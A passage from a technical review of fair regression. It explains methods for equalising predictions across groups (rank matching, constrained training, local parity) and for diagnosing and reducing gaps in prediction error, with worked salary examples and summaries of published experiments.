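For the law students, parity itself cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. If the predictions are roughly normal, a KS distance of 0.11 means that the groups are 0.28 standard deviations apart. Closing that gap raises the MSE by at most 0.25 × 0.28², or 2%, of the variance of the predictions. Grades on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so parity can add at most 0.005 to the MSE. The MSE rose by 0.018. The rest probably comes from estimating the ranks from a sample and from the choice of model settings, since Chzhen and colleagues shortlisted settings with an MSE close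 to the best and then picked the one with the lowest KS. Where the original gap is small, a firm should check whether the adjustment reduces accuracy more than the gap warrants.

### Constraining the model during training

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu add statistical parity as a constraint during training. For every cut-off, the proportion of each group with a prediction below it may differ from the proportion in the whole population by at most a tolerance ε. When group A makes up 80% of the population, the difference between group B and the whole population is 0.8 times the difference between B and A, so a tolerance of 0.04 allows a KS distance of up to 0.05 between the groups.

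The algorithm rounds predictions to a grid and attaches a penalty to each combination of group and cut-off. It then alternates between fitting a model with the current penalties added to the prediction error and raising the penalties wherever the fitted model exceeds the tolerance. The final predictor picks at random among the fitted models, so it too can give different predictions to people with identical CVs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* that the rounding adds error and another setting to tune.

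Rank matching is simpler than constrained training. It works with any model, including one the firm bought and cannot retrain, and the firm can change the tolerance later without refitting. One clear advantage of constrained training is that the finished model does not need group labels, although the algorithm uses them during training to measure violations.

### When the model may not use the group

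Rank matching needs the group label because it starts from a person's rank in their own group. Guessing the label risks a wrong adjustment. For example, if the firm mistakes the person in B with a prediction of 55 for a member of A, it places them at the 31st percentile of A and adjusts their prediction to 53 instead of 63.

Divol and Gaucher derived the best group-blind model under parity, which does not assign anyone to a group. To use it, a firm would have to estimate the best group-blind prediction and d(x), which measures how strongly the inputs point to one group. Estimating d(x) amounts to training a model to predict the group, and errors in that model leave a gap between the groups' predictions. Predicting the group also exposes the firm to an objection that Chzhen and Schreuder raise against their own group-blind rule, that the correction relies on guessing each person's group.

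A firm that is allowed to use the group at prediction time should use rank matching. Otherwise, it can constrain the training of a group-blind model, but it should expect to lose more accuracy for the same gap if the inputs reveal the group only weakly.

### Closing part of the gap

Halving the gap between the groups adds only a quarter of the error that full parity adds, 4 instead of 16 in Case 1. Wang and colleagues derive this from an identity. At every rank, the excess MSE of any pair of adjusted values splits into two parts:

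(change in the share-weighted average)² + p(1 − p) × (change in the gap)².

Changing the weighted average adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best rule keeps it fixed. The added error grows with the square of the change in the gap. The firm averages the fully adjusted prediction with the original one, so the person in B with an original prediction of 55 and an adjusted one of 63 gets 59.

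Shrinking every gap by the same factor in this way is best if the limit is on W. Other limits call for other rules:

- If the limit is on W₁, the average gap, the rule subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank and closes the gaps that are smaller than that amount.
- If the limit is on the largest gap at any rank, the rule cuts larger gaps down to the limit and leaves the others unchanged.

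All three rules give the same result in Case 1, where the gap is 10 everywhere. They differ when the groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 10 and 5. The gap then grows towards the ends of the scale, and a limit of 5 on the largest gap changes the predictions of only the 32% of people who are more than one standard deviation from their group's mean.

Wang and colleagues also applied their rules to 207,019 Californian adults in a 2018 census survey, with the logarithm of income as the target and white and non-white adults as the groups. Enforcing exact parity on the calibration sample reduced the gap on new people by more than 90% and lowered R-squared from 0.582 to 0.574. Leaving about half the gap in place avoided 61% of that loss, compared with the 73% predicted by the identity. Most of this difference arises because the procedure passes predictions through ranks estimated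 from a sample. Even with a tolerance that left 97% of the gap in place, R-squared was 0.0008 lower than for the unadjusted model, about a tenth of the loss under exact parity. By the identity, closing 3% of the gap should barely lower R-squared.

A tolerance can also be relative. Wang and colleagues fix theirs in units of the prediction, while Chzhen and Schreuder (2022) set theirs as a fraction of the unconstrained model's unfairness, measured by squared distance. Allowing half of that unfairness in Case 1 therefore leaves a gap of 7.1 and adds only 1.4 to the MSE. Anyone who reports that a model "halves the disparity" should state whether they mean the gap or the squared distance.

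### Parity only where it affects a decision

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* gives the best rule for a firm that needs parity only at certain cut-offs. Each person gets the value that minimises the squared change to their prediction, multiplied by their group's share of the population, plus a penalty for each cut-off the value falls below. The penalties can be negative and differ between groups. The method searches for penalties that put the same proportion of each group below each cut-off.

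With one cut-off at 70 in Case 1, the charges are −8.9 for A and +8.9 for B. Lowering a prediction in A from 72 to just below 70 adds 0.8 × 2² = 3.2 to the weighted squared error. This is less than 8.9, so the rule lowers it. Lowering a prediction of 75 would add 20, so the rule leaves it unchanged. In B, raising a prediction from 65 to 70 adds 0.2 × 5² = 5, so the rule raises it, but it leaves a prediction of 60 unchanged because raising it would add 20. About 9% of each group ends up above the cut-off.

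This adds very little error, but three-quarters of the people from group B above the cut-off have a prediction of almost exactly 70. An employer who interviews everyone above 70 will treat them like the other candidates above the cut-off, but one who ranks candidates and starts from the top will reach them last.

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* deals with this by requiring equal distributions everywhere above the threshold. People above a chosen rank in their group get the share-weighted average from rank matching, and everyone else keeps their own prediction, capped at the threshold. In Case 1 with a threshold of 70, the rule with the least error applies the average to the top 7.4% of each group. The table compares the options.

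| Rule in Case 1 | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE | Above 70: A / B | Above 60: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 36 | 36 | 36 | 15.9% / 2.3% | 50% / 16% |
| Parity at 70 only | 36.2 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 9.1% / 9.1% | 50% / 16% |
| Parity everywhere above 70 | 36.8 | 40.7 | 37.6 | 7.4% / 7.4% | 50% / 16% |
| Half the gap closed | 37 | 52 | 40 | 13.6% / 5.5% | 46% / 27% |
| Full parity | 40 | 100 | 52 | 11.5% / 11.5% | 42% / 42% |

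The local rules need a fixed cut-off, because they leave the gap at a cut-off of 60 as large as before. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* recommends that firms publish their cut-offs, test other cut-offs, and also check errors and subgroups.

Both local methods use unlabelled data and have bounds that hold for any model. For parity in the tail, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as in full rank matching, but N is now the size of the whole unlabelled sample. The method for separate cut-offs rounds predictions to K values, and its bound has an extra term proportional to K²/N. The recommended K is the cube root of N, which is only 10 for a sample of 1,000. The paper's simulations used 201 values with 4,000 observations, which makes the extra term about 10 and the bound uninformative. The method still reduced the gaps at the chosen cut-offs, so the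 bound appears to be pessimistic.

### Parity among comparable people

A firm may accept one reason for a gap between groups, such as a difference in experience, and want parity only among people with the same experience. It can then apply rank matching separately at each level of experience.

In a variant of Case 1, senior staff earn 10 more than junior staff in both groups, and 60% of A but only 20% of B are senior. The average best predictions are 64 for seniors and 54 for juniors in A, and 58 and 48 in B, so the overall averages are still 60 and 50. The difference in seniority accounts for 4 of the gap of 10, and the other 6 is the gap between A and B staff at the same level. If the spread is the same everywhere, closing the gap of 6 at each level adds about 5.2 to the overall MSE, compared with 16 for full parity in Case 1.

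The remaining gap is 4.6 rather than 4 because the adjustment widens the difference between seniors and juniors from 10 to 11.5, which favours the group with more seniors. Group A makes up 92% of seniors, so the common average for seniors, 63.5, is close to A's average. A makes up only 67% of juniors, whose common average is 52. The firm can avoid this widening by weighting the groups by their overall shares, 80% and 20%, at both levels. The remaining gap is then exactly 4, but the overall MSE rises by 5.8 instead of 5.2.

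Each additional permitted variable splits the sample further. Here seniors in B make up 4% of the population, or 40 people in a sample of 1,000, so the bound of 6/√(N + 1) is close to 1.

### Errors other than squared error

The share-weighted average in step 6 is the best choice for squared error. For other measures of error, Feng and colleagues replace the last two steps. They rank each person within their group as before, then use everyone's data to fit a single rising curve that predicts the recorded outcome from the rank, minimizing the firm's chosen measure of error. Any such curve satisfies parity because ranks are distributed identically in every group. With squared error, the result again approaches the share-weighted average. Unlike the original procedure, this one needs recorded outcomes for the adjustment.

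The value that both groups receive at a given rank depends on the error measure. If the firm in Case 1 minimises the average absolute error and the noise is normal, people at the median of either group get 58.4 instead of 58, because the best value is now the median of the pooled salaries at that rank. With the Poisson model for counts, such as the number of daily activities for which an elderly person needs help, the method averages the expected counts, not their logarithms. If the expected counts at some rank are 1 in A and 4 in B, the common value is 1.6. Averaging the logarithms, the scale such models usually work on, would give 1.3.

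Feng and colleagues tested the approach on the crime data by predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the crime rate for each community. Over 100 random splits, the approach had less error than an earlier method for fair quantile regression and kept the KS distance low. The earlier method is designed to find the fair predictions closest to the unconstrained ones, rather than those with the smallest error. It also estimates a separate curve for each group, which is unstable for small groups.

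The theory assumes that people with the same best prediction have the same distribution of outcomes regardless of group. Case 2 breaks this assumption because salaries in B are noisier. This does not matter for squared error, but the theorem no longer applies to absolute error or percentiles.

### How accurate a fair model can become

With limited data, no method finds the best predictor under parity exactly. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, asks how quickly the error can shrink as the data grow, in the worst case over a class of possible populations. The error here is the average squared distance from the best predictor under parity. Fukuchi proves that the best fair method lies between two limits. Its error cannot shrink faster than that of the best ordinary regression, and adjusting an ordinary regression afterwards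 achieves an error of at most a constant times

L² × (weighted average of the groups' regression errors) + (ñ / ln ñ)^(−α/(α+β)).

The first term is the error of the unconstrained models. L limits how much the adjustment may stretch or compress differences between people's predictions. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the common distribution has a standard deviation of 9, so the adjustment stretches B's predictions by a factor of 1.8, which also magnifies the model's mistakes for B. The second term is the error in estimating the adjustment, where α and β describe how hard the adjustment is to approximate. If this term shrinks faster than the first, the fair model's error shrinks as fast as an ordinary model's. A firm that adjusts its predictions after training can then improve its fair predictions just by improving its ordinary model.

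ñ is the smallest ratio of a group's sample size to its weight. With 800 people from A and 200 from B, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give ñ = 1,000. If the firm weights the groups equally to spread the error more evenly, ñ falls to 200/0.5 = 400, so the adjustment is harder to estimate.

### What can go wrong after the adjustment

Most failures of statistical parity do not show up in the sample used for the adjustment, because the adjustment makes the groups' prediction distributions match there. An auditor has to check predictions for new people, but can do so before their salaries are known.

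If the sample from one group is too small, the KS distance between the groups' predictions can be near zero in the adjustment sample but much larger on new people. The remedy is to collect more unlabelled data from the small group, since more people from the large group barely help.

**Tied predictions.** An auditor can run the adjustment twice with different random numbers and compare each person's two predictions. If they differ by more than a rounding error, random tie-breaking is affecting people's salaries. A model with smoother predictions avoids these ties.

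**Changing populations.** If only the groups' shares change, the predictions still satisfy parity but become less accurate. Suppose B grows from 20% to 50% in Case 1 while the firm keeps its old weights. Both groups still have an average prediction of 58, but the average salary is now 55, so the firm overpays by 3 per person. The overall excess MSE is 34, compared with 25 under new weights. Parity fails if the people within a group change. If better-qualified applicants raise B's original predictions by 5, the old adjustment still adds 8, and B's average prediction ends up 5 above A's.

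A firm that enforces only the weak form of parity, equal mean predictions, can report a gap of zero even when the groups' predictions are distributed differently. Comparing a few percentiles reveals the difference. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the 90th percentile is 70.8 in A and 64.4 in B.

**Unequal subgroups.** Rank matching preserves the order within each group, so a subgroup at the bottom of B stays there. If older people in B have an average prediction of 45 and younger people 55, the adjustment raises both averages by 8 and leaves them 10 apart. The firm can treat every combination of characteristics as its own group, which leaves fewer people in each group. With 100 people in each half of B, the bound on the remaining KS distance rises from 0.42 to 0.60.

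With several groups, the auditor should compare every pair. Wang and colleagues split the Californian adults into white, Black and Asian groups, and about three-quarters of the calibration sample was white. At every tolerance, the largest gap on new people was between Black and Asian adults. Comparing each group only with white adults would have missed this gap.

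## How to reduce or equalise a gap in error

A firm that finds a gap between two groups' errors should identify the cause before changing the model, because each cause needs a different remedy. In Case 2, for example, B's larger error is all noise, so no training method can bring it below 64 with the current inputs, but adding a new input might.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts. For squared error,

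MSE in a group = noise + bias + variance.

Excess error is the sum of bias and variance, which are defined by training the same kind of model on many samples of the same size. Bias is the average squared distance between the mean of these models' predictions and the best prediction. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual models' predictions and that mean.

Bias often comes from one shared model that fits the larger group better. In the earlier example, where the groups have identical CVs but salaries are 10 lower in B, this bias adds 4 to A's MSE and 64 to B's.

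Error from variance is larger when a group has few examples. If the firm fits a separate linear regression to each group, with 20 normally distributed inputs and a noise variance of 36, variance adds an expected 36 × 20 / (n − 21) to the MSE, where n is the number of people in the group's training data. This is 0.9 for 800 people and 4.0 for 200.

| Cause of the larger error in B | Test | Remedy |
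|---|---|---|
| Noise | The error stays high with more data and more flexible models, and people in B with nearly identical inputs earn very different salaries | New inputs |
| Bias | A more flexible model, or one fitted to B alone, has a smaller error on new people in B | A group-aware or more flexible model, or more weight on B |
| Variance | Predictions for B change a lot when the firm refits the model on resampled data, and the error in B still falls as the sample grows | More examples from B |

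To test for variance, Chen and colleagues train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They tried this on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed more of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. This difference shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A firm that forced the two rates together at 1,000 examples might have given up accuracy to remove a gap that more data would have reduced.

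The level δ combines noise with any bias that more data cannot remove. Comparing two models with the same inputs partly separates noise from bias, because the noise is the same for both models and cancels in the difference between their errors. Estimating the noise itself is harder. One method is to pair people with nearly identical inputs and take half the average squared difference between their salaries, which would give about 36 in A and 64 in B in Case 2. With many inputs, even the closest pairs are not identical, so the estimate is usually too high. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of noise is certain to converge without further assumptions about the data.

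If noise is the cause, the firm needs to know which input is missing. To find it, Chen and colleagues look for subgroups with an unusually large gap. In the census data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 16% of high-earning men in such jobs. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, so a finer classification of managerial jobs could help.

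### Equal measurement error can produce unequal prediction error

An input can be equally unreliable for everyone and still cause a gap in error between groups. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, assume that a person's true characteristics determine the target exactly, but that the model's inputs measure them with random error whose size does not depend on the group.

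Case 1 fits this description. Salary depends only on skill, and the CV gives a skill score, in units of salary, with a random error of variance 49. A group-aware model has an MSE of 36 in both groups. The best group-blind linear model has an MSE of 36.3 in A and 39.9 in B. Because the score is unreliable, the model moves every prediction 24% of the way from the score to the population average of 58. B's average salary is further from 58 than A's, so the model overpredicts salaries in B by 1.9 on average and underpredicts salaries in A by 0.5.

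Let Λ be the share of the score's variance that is measurement error, here 0.24. When the true score equals the salary, Khani and Liang's formula becomes

MSE in B − MSE in A = Λ² × (variance in B − variance in A) + (share of A − share of B) × Λ² × (difference in means)².

In Case 1 the first term is zero and the second is 0.6 × 0.24² × 100, about 3.5. More data would not change it.

Letting a linear model use the group removes the second term but not the first, so groups with different spreads still have different errors. It also has a drawback for individuals, because in Case 1 two people with the same skill score but different groups now get predictions 2.6 apart.

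Khani and Liang added random noise to the inputs of three real datasets. Among law students, 86% of whom were white, the error gap between racial groups grew with the noise for the group-blind model but not for the group-aware model. The gap between men and women, who had nearly the same distribution of grades, did not grow with either model.

### Why different targets do not make a gap inevitable

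Chi and colleagues split the gap in another way. They ask how much of it could come from the groups having different targets, and how much from the model treating people with the same target differently. Let M be the largest absolute value that a target or prediction can take. Let TV be the total variation distance between the groups' targets, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Their theorem states that

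error gap ≤ 8M² × TV + 3M × D,

where D is the difference between the groups' average predictions for people with the same target, averaged over one group's targets. One may use whichever group gives the smaller D.

The proof first gives group A the same mix of targets as group B. Squared errors have a maximum, so this changes the average error by at most the first term. The remaining gap comes from people who have the same target but different predictions.

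The second term is too small as stated because it compares only average predictions. Suppose half of each group earns 50 and half earns 70. In A, the model predicts 55 for everyone who earns 50 and 65 for everyone who earns 70. In B, it predicts 50 or 60 with equal probability for people who earn 50, and 60 or 70 with equal probability for people who earn 70. The groups have the same target distribution and the same average prediction at each salary, so the bound is zero. But the MSE is 25 in A and 50 in B.

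The inequality holds if one replaces 3M × D with 4M times the average Wasserstein distance W₁ between the groups' predictions at each target. W₁ compares whole distributions, so it captures the extra scatter in B.

An upper bound like this does not imply that a gap is inevitable, and it can be very loose. In Case 1, suppose salaries run from 0 to 200 and we measure them from the midpoint, so M is 100. TV is 0.33 and W₁ is 2.6 at every salary, so the corrected bound is about 27,600, although the best group-aware model has a gap of zero.

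Chi and colleagues also support their claim that a gap is inevitable with a diagram of one group's error against the other's. They use their bounds to mark out a region of the diagram, and they place the model with the smallest overall error at a corner of that region, away from the line of equal errors. The bounds imply that every model lies inside the region, but not that any model reaches a corner. In Case 1, the best model lies on the line of equal errors.

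Groups with similar targets can also have different errors. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hospital mortality was 10.3% among Hispanic patients and 10.9% among Black patients, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

### Better inputs and more data

Chen and colleagues prove that when the groups' noise differs, a model can have equal errors only if it gets new information or takes on extra bias or variance. The table shows both options in Case 2, and a third possibility in which a new input reduces error for both groups, but more for A.

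| Case 2 | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictions | 36 | 64 | 41.6 | 28 |
| Equal errors, same inputs | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| New input that brings B's noise down to 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| New input that lowers A's noise by 20 and B's by 10 | 16 | 54 | 23.6 | 38 |

With the same inputs, the firm can equalise the errors only by making A's predictions worse, for example by adding random numbers with a variance of 28 to them. This raises the overall MSE by 54% without improving B's predictions. The firm could instead equalise the errors without making either group's predictions worse, but it would need a new input that explains 44% of the variation in B's salaries that the CV leaves unexplained.

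The last row shows the risk of using the gap as the only measure of progress. Both groups have smaller errors than before, but the gap has grown from 28 to 38. A firm that required accuracy parity would have to reject this input or give up some of the accuracy it adds.

If variance causes the gap, more examples from the group with the higher error may be enough to close it. Chen and colleagues predicted the ratings in book reviews from the text. The MSE was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the 95% interval for the gap was 0.136 ± 0.048. Their analysis suggests that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the whole gap. Chi and colleagues object that collecting data is slow, expensive or impossible in some fields, such as education, which is a reason to consider the other remedies.

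### Why equal sample sizes do not give equal errors

Fallah and colleagues show why collecting as many examples from B as from A may not equalise the errors when both groups must share one linear model. A mistake in one of the model's coefficients affects both groups, whichever group's data caused it. The same mistake causes larger errors for the group whose inputs vary more.

Suppose the estimated coefficient of an input is wrong by 0.1. This adds 0.1² times the input's average squared value to the MSE. If that average is 100 in A and 400 in B, the mistake adds 1 to A's MSE and 4 to B's, even if the firm sampled both groups equally. If the inputs have the same covariances in both groups, and the firm knows those covariances, the expected additions to MSE are equal even when the sample sizes differ.

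Their simulations used 15 inputs. With 30 people in each group and inputs 2.5 times as spread out in one group, estimation raised that group's error more than the other group's. With 50 people in one group, 30 in the other and equally spread inputs, estimation raised both groups' errors by roughly the same amount.

Fallah and colleagues also derive the split of a sampling budget that adds the least error overall. The firm first decides how much weight each group's error should have. If it knows the covariances of the inputs, and these differ between groups only in scale, the best ratio of sample sizes is

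(weight of A × noise in A × spread of inputs in A) / (weight of B × noise in B × spread of inputs in B),

where noise means its standard deviation. In Case 2 with equally spread inputs, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a ratio of 4.8 to 1.6, so a budget of 1,000 people splits into 750 and 250. With equal weights the ratio is 6 to 8, or about 430 and 570.

The best split moves closer to half and half when the firm has to estimate the input covariances and the groups need very different coefficients. The shared model is then a compromise between two models that are far apart, and a poor estimate of either group's covariance shifts it away from the best compromise.

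Estimation can also cause a small overall loss but a larger shift in error between the groups. With large samples, a given group ends up with a smaller error than the firm intended about half the time, while the other group ends up with a larger one. A firm should therefore check each group's error on new people, however carefully it designed the sample.

### Group-aware and separate models

If bias from a shared model causes the gap, letting the model use group membership can reduce both groups' errors. In the example with identical CVs and Case 1 noise, the errors fall from 40 in A and 100 in B to 36 in both.

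Fitting a separate model for each group also removes this bias, but each model learns from fewer people. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups. A compromise is to fit one model with the group as an extra input. If the 20 inputs affect salaries in the same way in both groups, this model needs only one extra coefficient, whereas separate regressions need a second set of 20.

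Group-aware models can also preserve old differences. Khani and Liang consider groups that start with different average characteristics and later become alike. In a group-blind linear model, the groups' average signed errors become equal at once. In a group-aware model, the difference shrinks only as new data outweigh the old, roughly in proportion to 1/K after K new batches. A firm that uses a group-aware model should therefore retrain often and give recent data more weight. In US lending, the law discourages separate models for each group, so a firm may not be able to use a group-aware model at all.

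### The levelling-down objection

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for cases where a firm makes the better-served group worse off only to reduce a disparity. Equalising the errors in Case 2 without new inputs is an example.

The disagreement is about whether a smaller gap has value in itself. Fallah and colleagues define one model as better than another only if neither group's error is larger, the gap is no larger, and at least one of the three is strictly smaller. Under this definition, the best model in Case 2 (errors of 36 and 64) does not beat the levelled-down one (64 and 64), because its gap is larger. Someone who counts only the groups' errors would prefer the best model.

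A practical argument for requiring equality anyway is that it gives the firm a stronger reason to improve its data. In Case 2, finding the input that closes the gap lowers the firm's overall MSE from 41.6 to 36 without the requirement, and from 64 to 36 with it. But until the firm finds such an input, which may not exist, the requirement makes predictions for A's members less accurate.

Some methods, such as *FairMT*, are meant to avoid levelling down by penalising only the worse-served group's excess over a reference, the smallest group error. With two groups, however, this penalty equals the squared error gap, so training can also reduce it by raising the reference. Suppose the firm in Case 2 minimises the overall MSE plus 0.1 times the squared gap. With the best predictions, the penalty is 78.4. This total is lowest when A's MSE rises from 36 to 60, which cuts the penalty to 1.6. To prevent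 this, training would have to treat the reference as a fixed number when adjusting the model.

### Minimising or capping the worst group's error

Minimising the largest group error (the minimax rule) is better than equalising errors. Suppose some model gives every group the same error, e. The minimax model's largest group error is at most e, so no group is worse off than under equal errors. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms for minimising the largest group error in classification and regression.

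Their algorithm is a repeated game between a learner, which fits models, and a regulator, which sets the weights of the groups:

1. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner fits the model that minimises the weighted sum of the groups' errors.
3. The regulator raises each group's weight by a factor that grows with its error.
4. The two repeat these steps many times, and the final predictor picks one of the fitted models at random.

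With two groups and errors between 0 and 1, about 3,500 rounds guarantee that the largest group error is within 0.01 of the smallest possible value. For squared error, the firm can average the models' predictions instead of picking a model at random, and this never raises any group's MSE. The model does not need group membership at prediction time, and the groups may overlap, as with race and sex. The difference between training error and error on new people depends mostly on the size of the smallest group.

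If groups A and B have identical CVs but salaries are 10 lower in B, a group-blind model predicts the same salaries for both. With the noise of Case 2 and training weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, the mean squared error is 40 in A and 128 in B. If the regulator raises B's weight to 0.64 and lowers A's to 0.36, both errors become about 77. This isn't levelling down, because predictions for B improve while those for A get worse.

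If the firm can use group membership, the minimax rule allows too many models. B's error cannot fall below 64, so any model with an error of 64 in B and at most 64 in A is optimal under the rule, including the levelled-down one. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks these ties by then minimising the second-largest group error, which gives 36 in A. Diana and colleagues propose minimising the overall error subject to a limit on every group's error, which gives the same result when the limit is 64.

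Agarwal, Dudík and Wu propose this kind of limit, called bounded group loss, in *Fair Regression*. The limit may differ between groups. The problem reduces to ordinary regression with a weight on each person, so the firm can use its existing training software. The table applies different limits to the group-blind example.

| Cap on each group's MSE | MSE in A | MSE in B | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
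| None | 40 | 128 | 57.6 |
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 66 |
| 77 (the smallest possible) | 77 | 77 | 77 |

Relaxing the cap from 77 to 90 lowers the overall MSE by 11. A firm should therefore compare several caps before choosing the strictest one.

A cap is useful even when no model can meet it. In Case 2, a group-aware model can't reduce B's error below the noise variance of 64, so to meet a cap of 50 the firm needs an input that explains at least 14 of that variance. *Fair Regression* recommends using caps this way to show where a group needs more data or better inputs. This also answers the argument about incentives, because the firm has a reason to improve B's predictions and no reason to worsen A's.

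The choice of what to cap still matters. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes minimum performance levels for every group as "leveling up", but warns that a rule requiring the same share of each group to have enough can level down. If the firm must predict salaries to within 5 for equal proportions of A and B, it could comply by making more of A's predictions miss that range.

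Chi and colleagues tested bounded group loss with neural networks on five datasets and averaged the results over ten random starts. The table compares the loosest and tightest caps they tried.

| Dataset | Loosest cap: R-squared | Error gap | Tightest cap: R-squared | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.370 | 0.073 | 0.351 | 0.061 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.151 | 0.0086 | 0.148 | 0.0072 |
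| Crime | 0.538 | 0.0238 | 0.392 | 0.0189 |
| Law students | 0.141 | 0.0101 | 0.141 | 0.0094 |
| Medical costs | 0.686 | 0.0144 | 0.680 | 0.0145 |

A cap limits how large each error may be, so it narrows a gap only when one group's error is above the limit and the model can reduce it. The tightest cap reduced the gap by a fifth on the crime data, but R-squared fell by more than a quarter. On the medical cost data, it did not reduce the gap.

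### Aligning representations given the target

Chi and colleagues designed two methods for firms that cannot collect more data and cannot use a person's group at prediction time. Both train a neural network made of an encoder, which turns the person's inputs into an internal representation, and a predictor, which turns that representation into a number.

They explain the training as a game between Alice, the encoder, and Bob, a second network. Bob tries to guess each person's group from Alice's representation and the person's actual target. Alice is trained to produce representations that predict the target well but do not help Bob. She cannot hide the group completely, because the target itself may reveal something about it. For example, a high salary makes membership of A more likely. At the best outcome for Alice, the representation adds nothing to what Bob can infer from the target.

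In CENet, a second network predicts the group, and the encoder balances lowering the prediction error against lowering that network's success. In WassersteinNet, the second network instead estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups, as in Zhao's Law School experiment, but it uses both the representation and the target. Both methods use group labels only during training.

The goal of the game is separation, which shrinks the second term of the theorem but leaves the first unchanged, so the errors can still differ. In Case 1, the group-blind linear model on the skill score already satisfies separation and has an error gap of 3.6, while the best group-aware model has no gap. Aligning representations in Case 1 would therefore create a gap for a firm that may use the group.

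Chi and colleagues compared the methods with bounded group loss and with a method that limits how well the group explains the predictions. The five datasets were:

- 48,842 people, with income above or below $50,000 as the target, grouped by sex;
- 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, with reoffending as the target, grouped by race;
- the crime data on 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether at least 80% of residents are white;
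- the 1,823 law students from Zhao's experiment, again grouped by sex;
- 364 simulated patients, with medical costs as the target, grouped by sex.

The new methods had the smallest error gaps on all five datasets and the best combinations of gap and R-squared on four. On the law student dataset, the gap shrank only with a large loss of R-squared. Chi and colleagues suspect that the noise in that dataset's inputs differs strongly between the sexes.

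CENet was also unstable. On the income, crime and medical data, putting more weight on the game sometimes failed to reduce the gap, and on the income and crime data it also reduced accuracy considerably. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which Bob's network only roughly approximates the best possible guesser. WassersteinNet was more reliable, so it is the better choice.

These results are weaker evidence than the rankings suggest. Two of the five targets are yes/no outcomes that Chi and colleagues treated as numbers. They also deliberately cut the medical data to 33 men and 331 women and tested on 30% of it, so the error for men depends on about ten people. They compare the methods by the gap and the overall R-squared, which do not show whether the worse-served group's error fell or the better-served group's error rose. A firm that tries either method should record each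 group's error before and after, and keep the original model if only the better-served group's error has changed.
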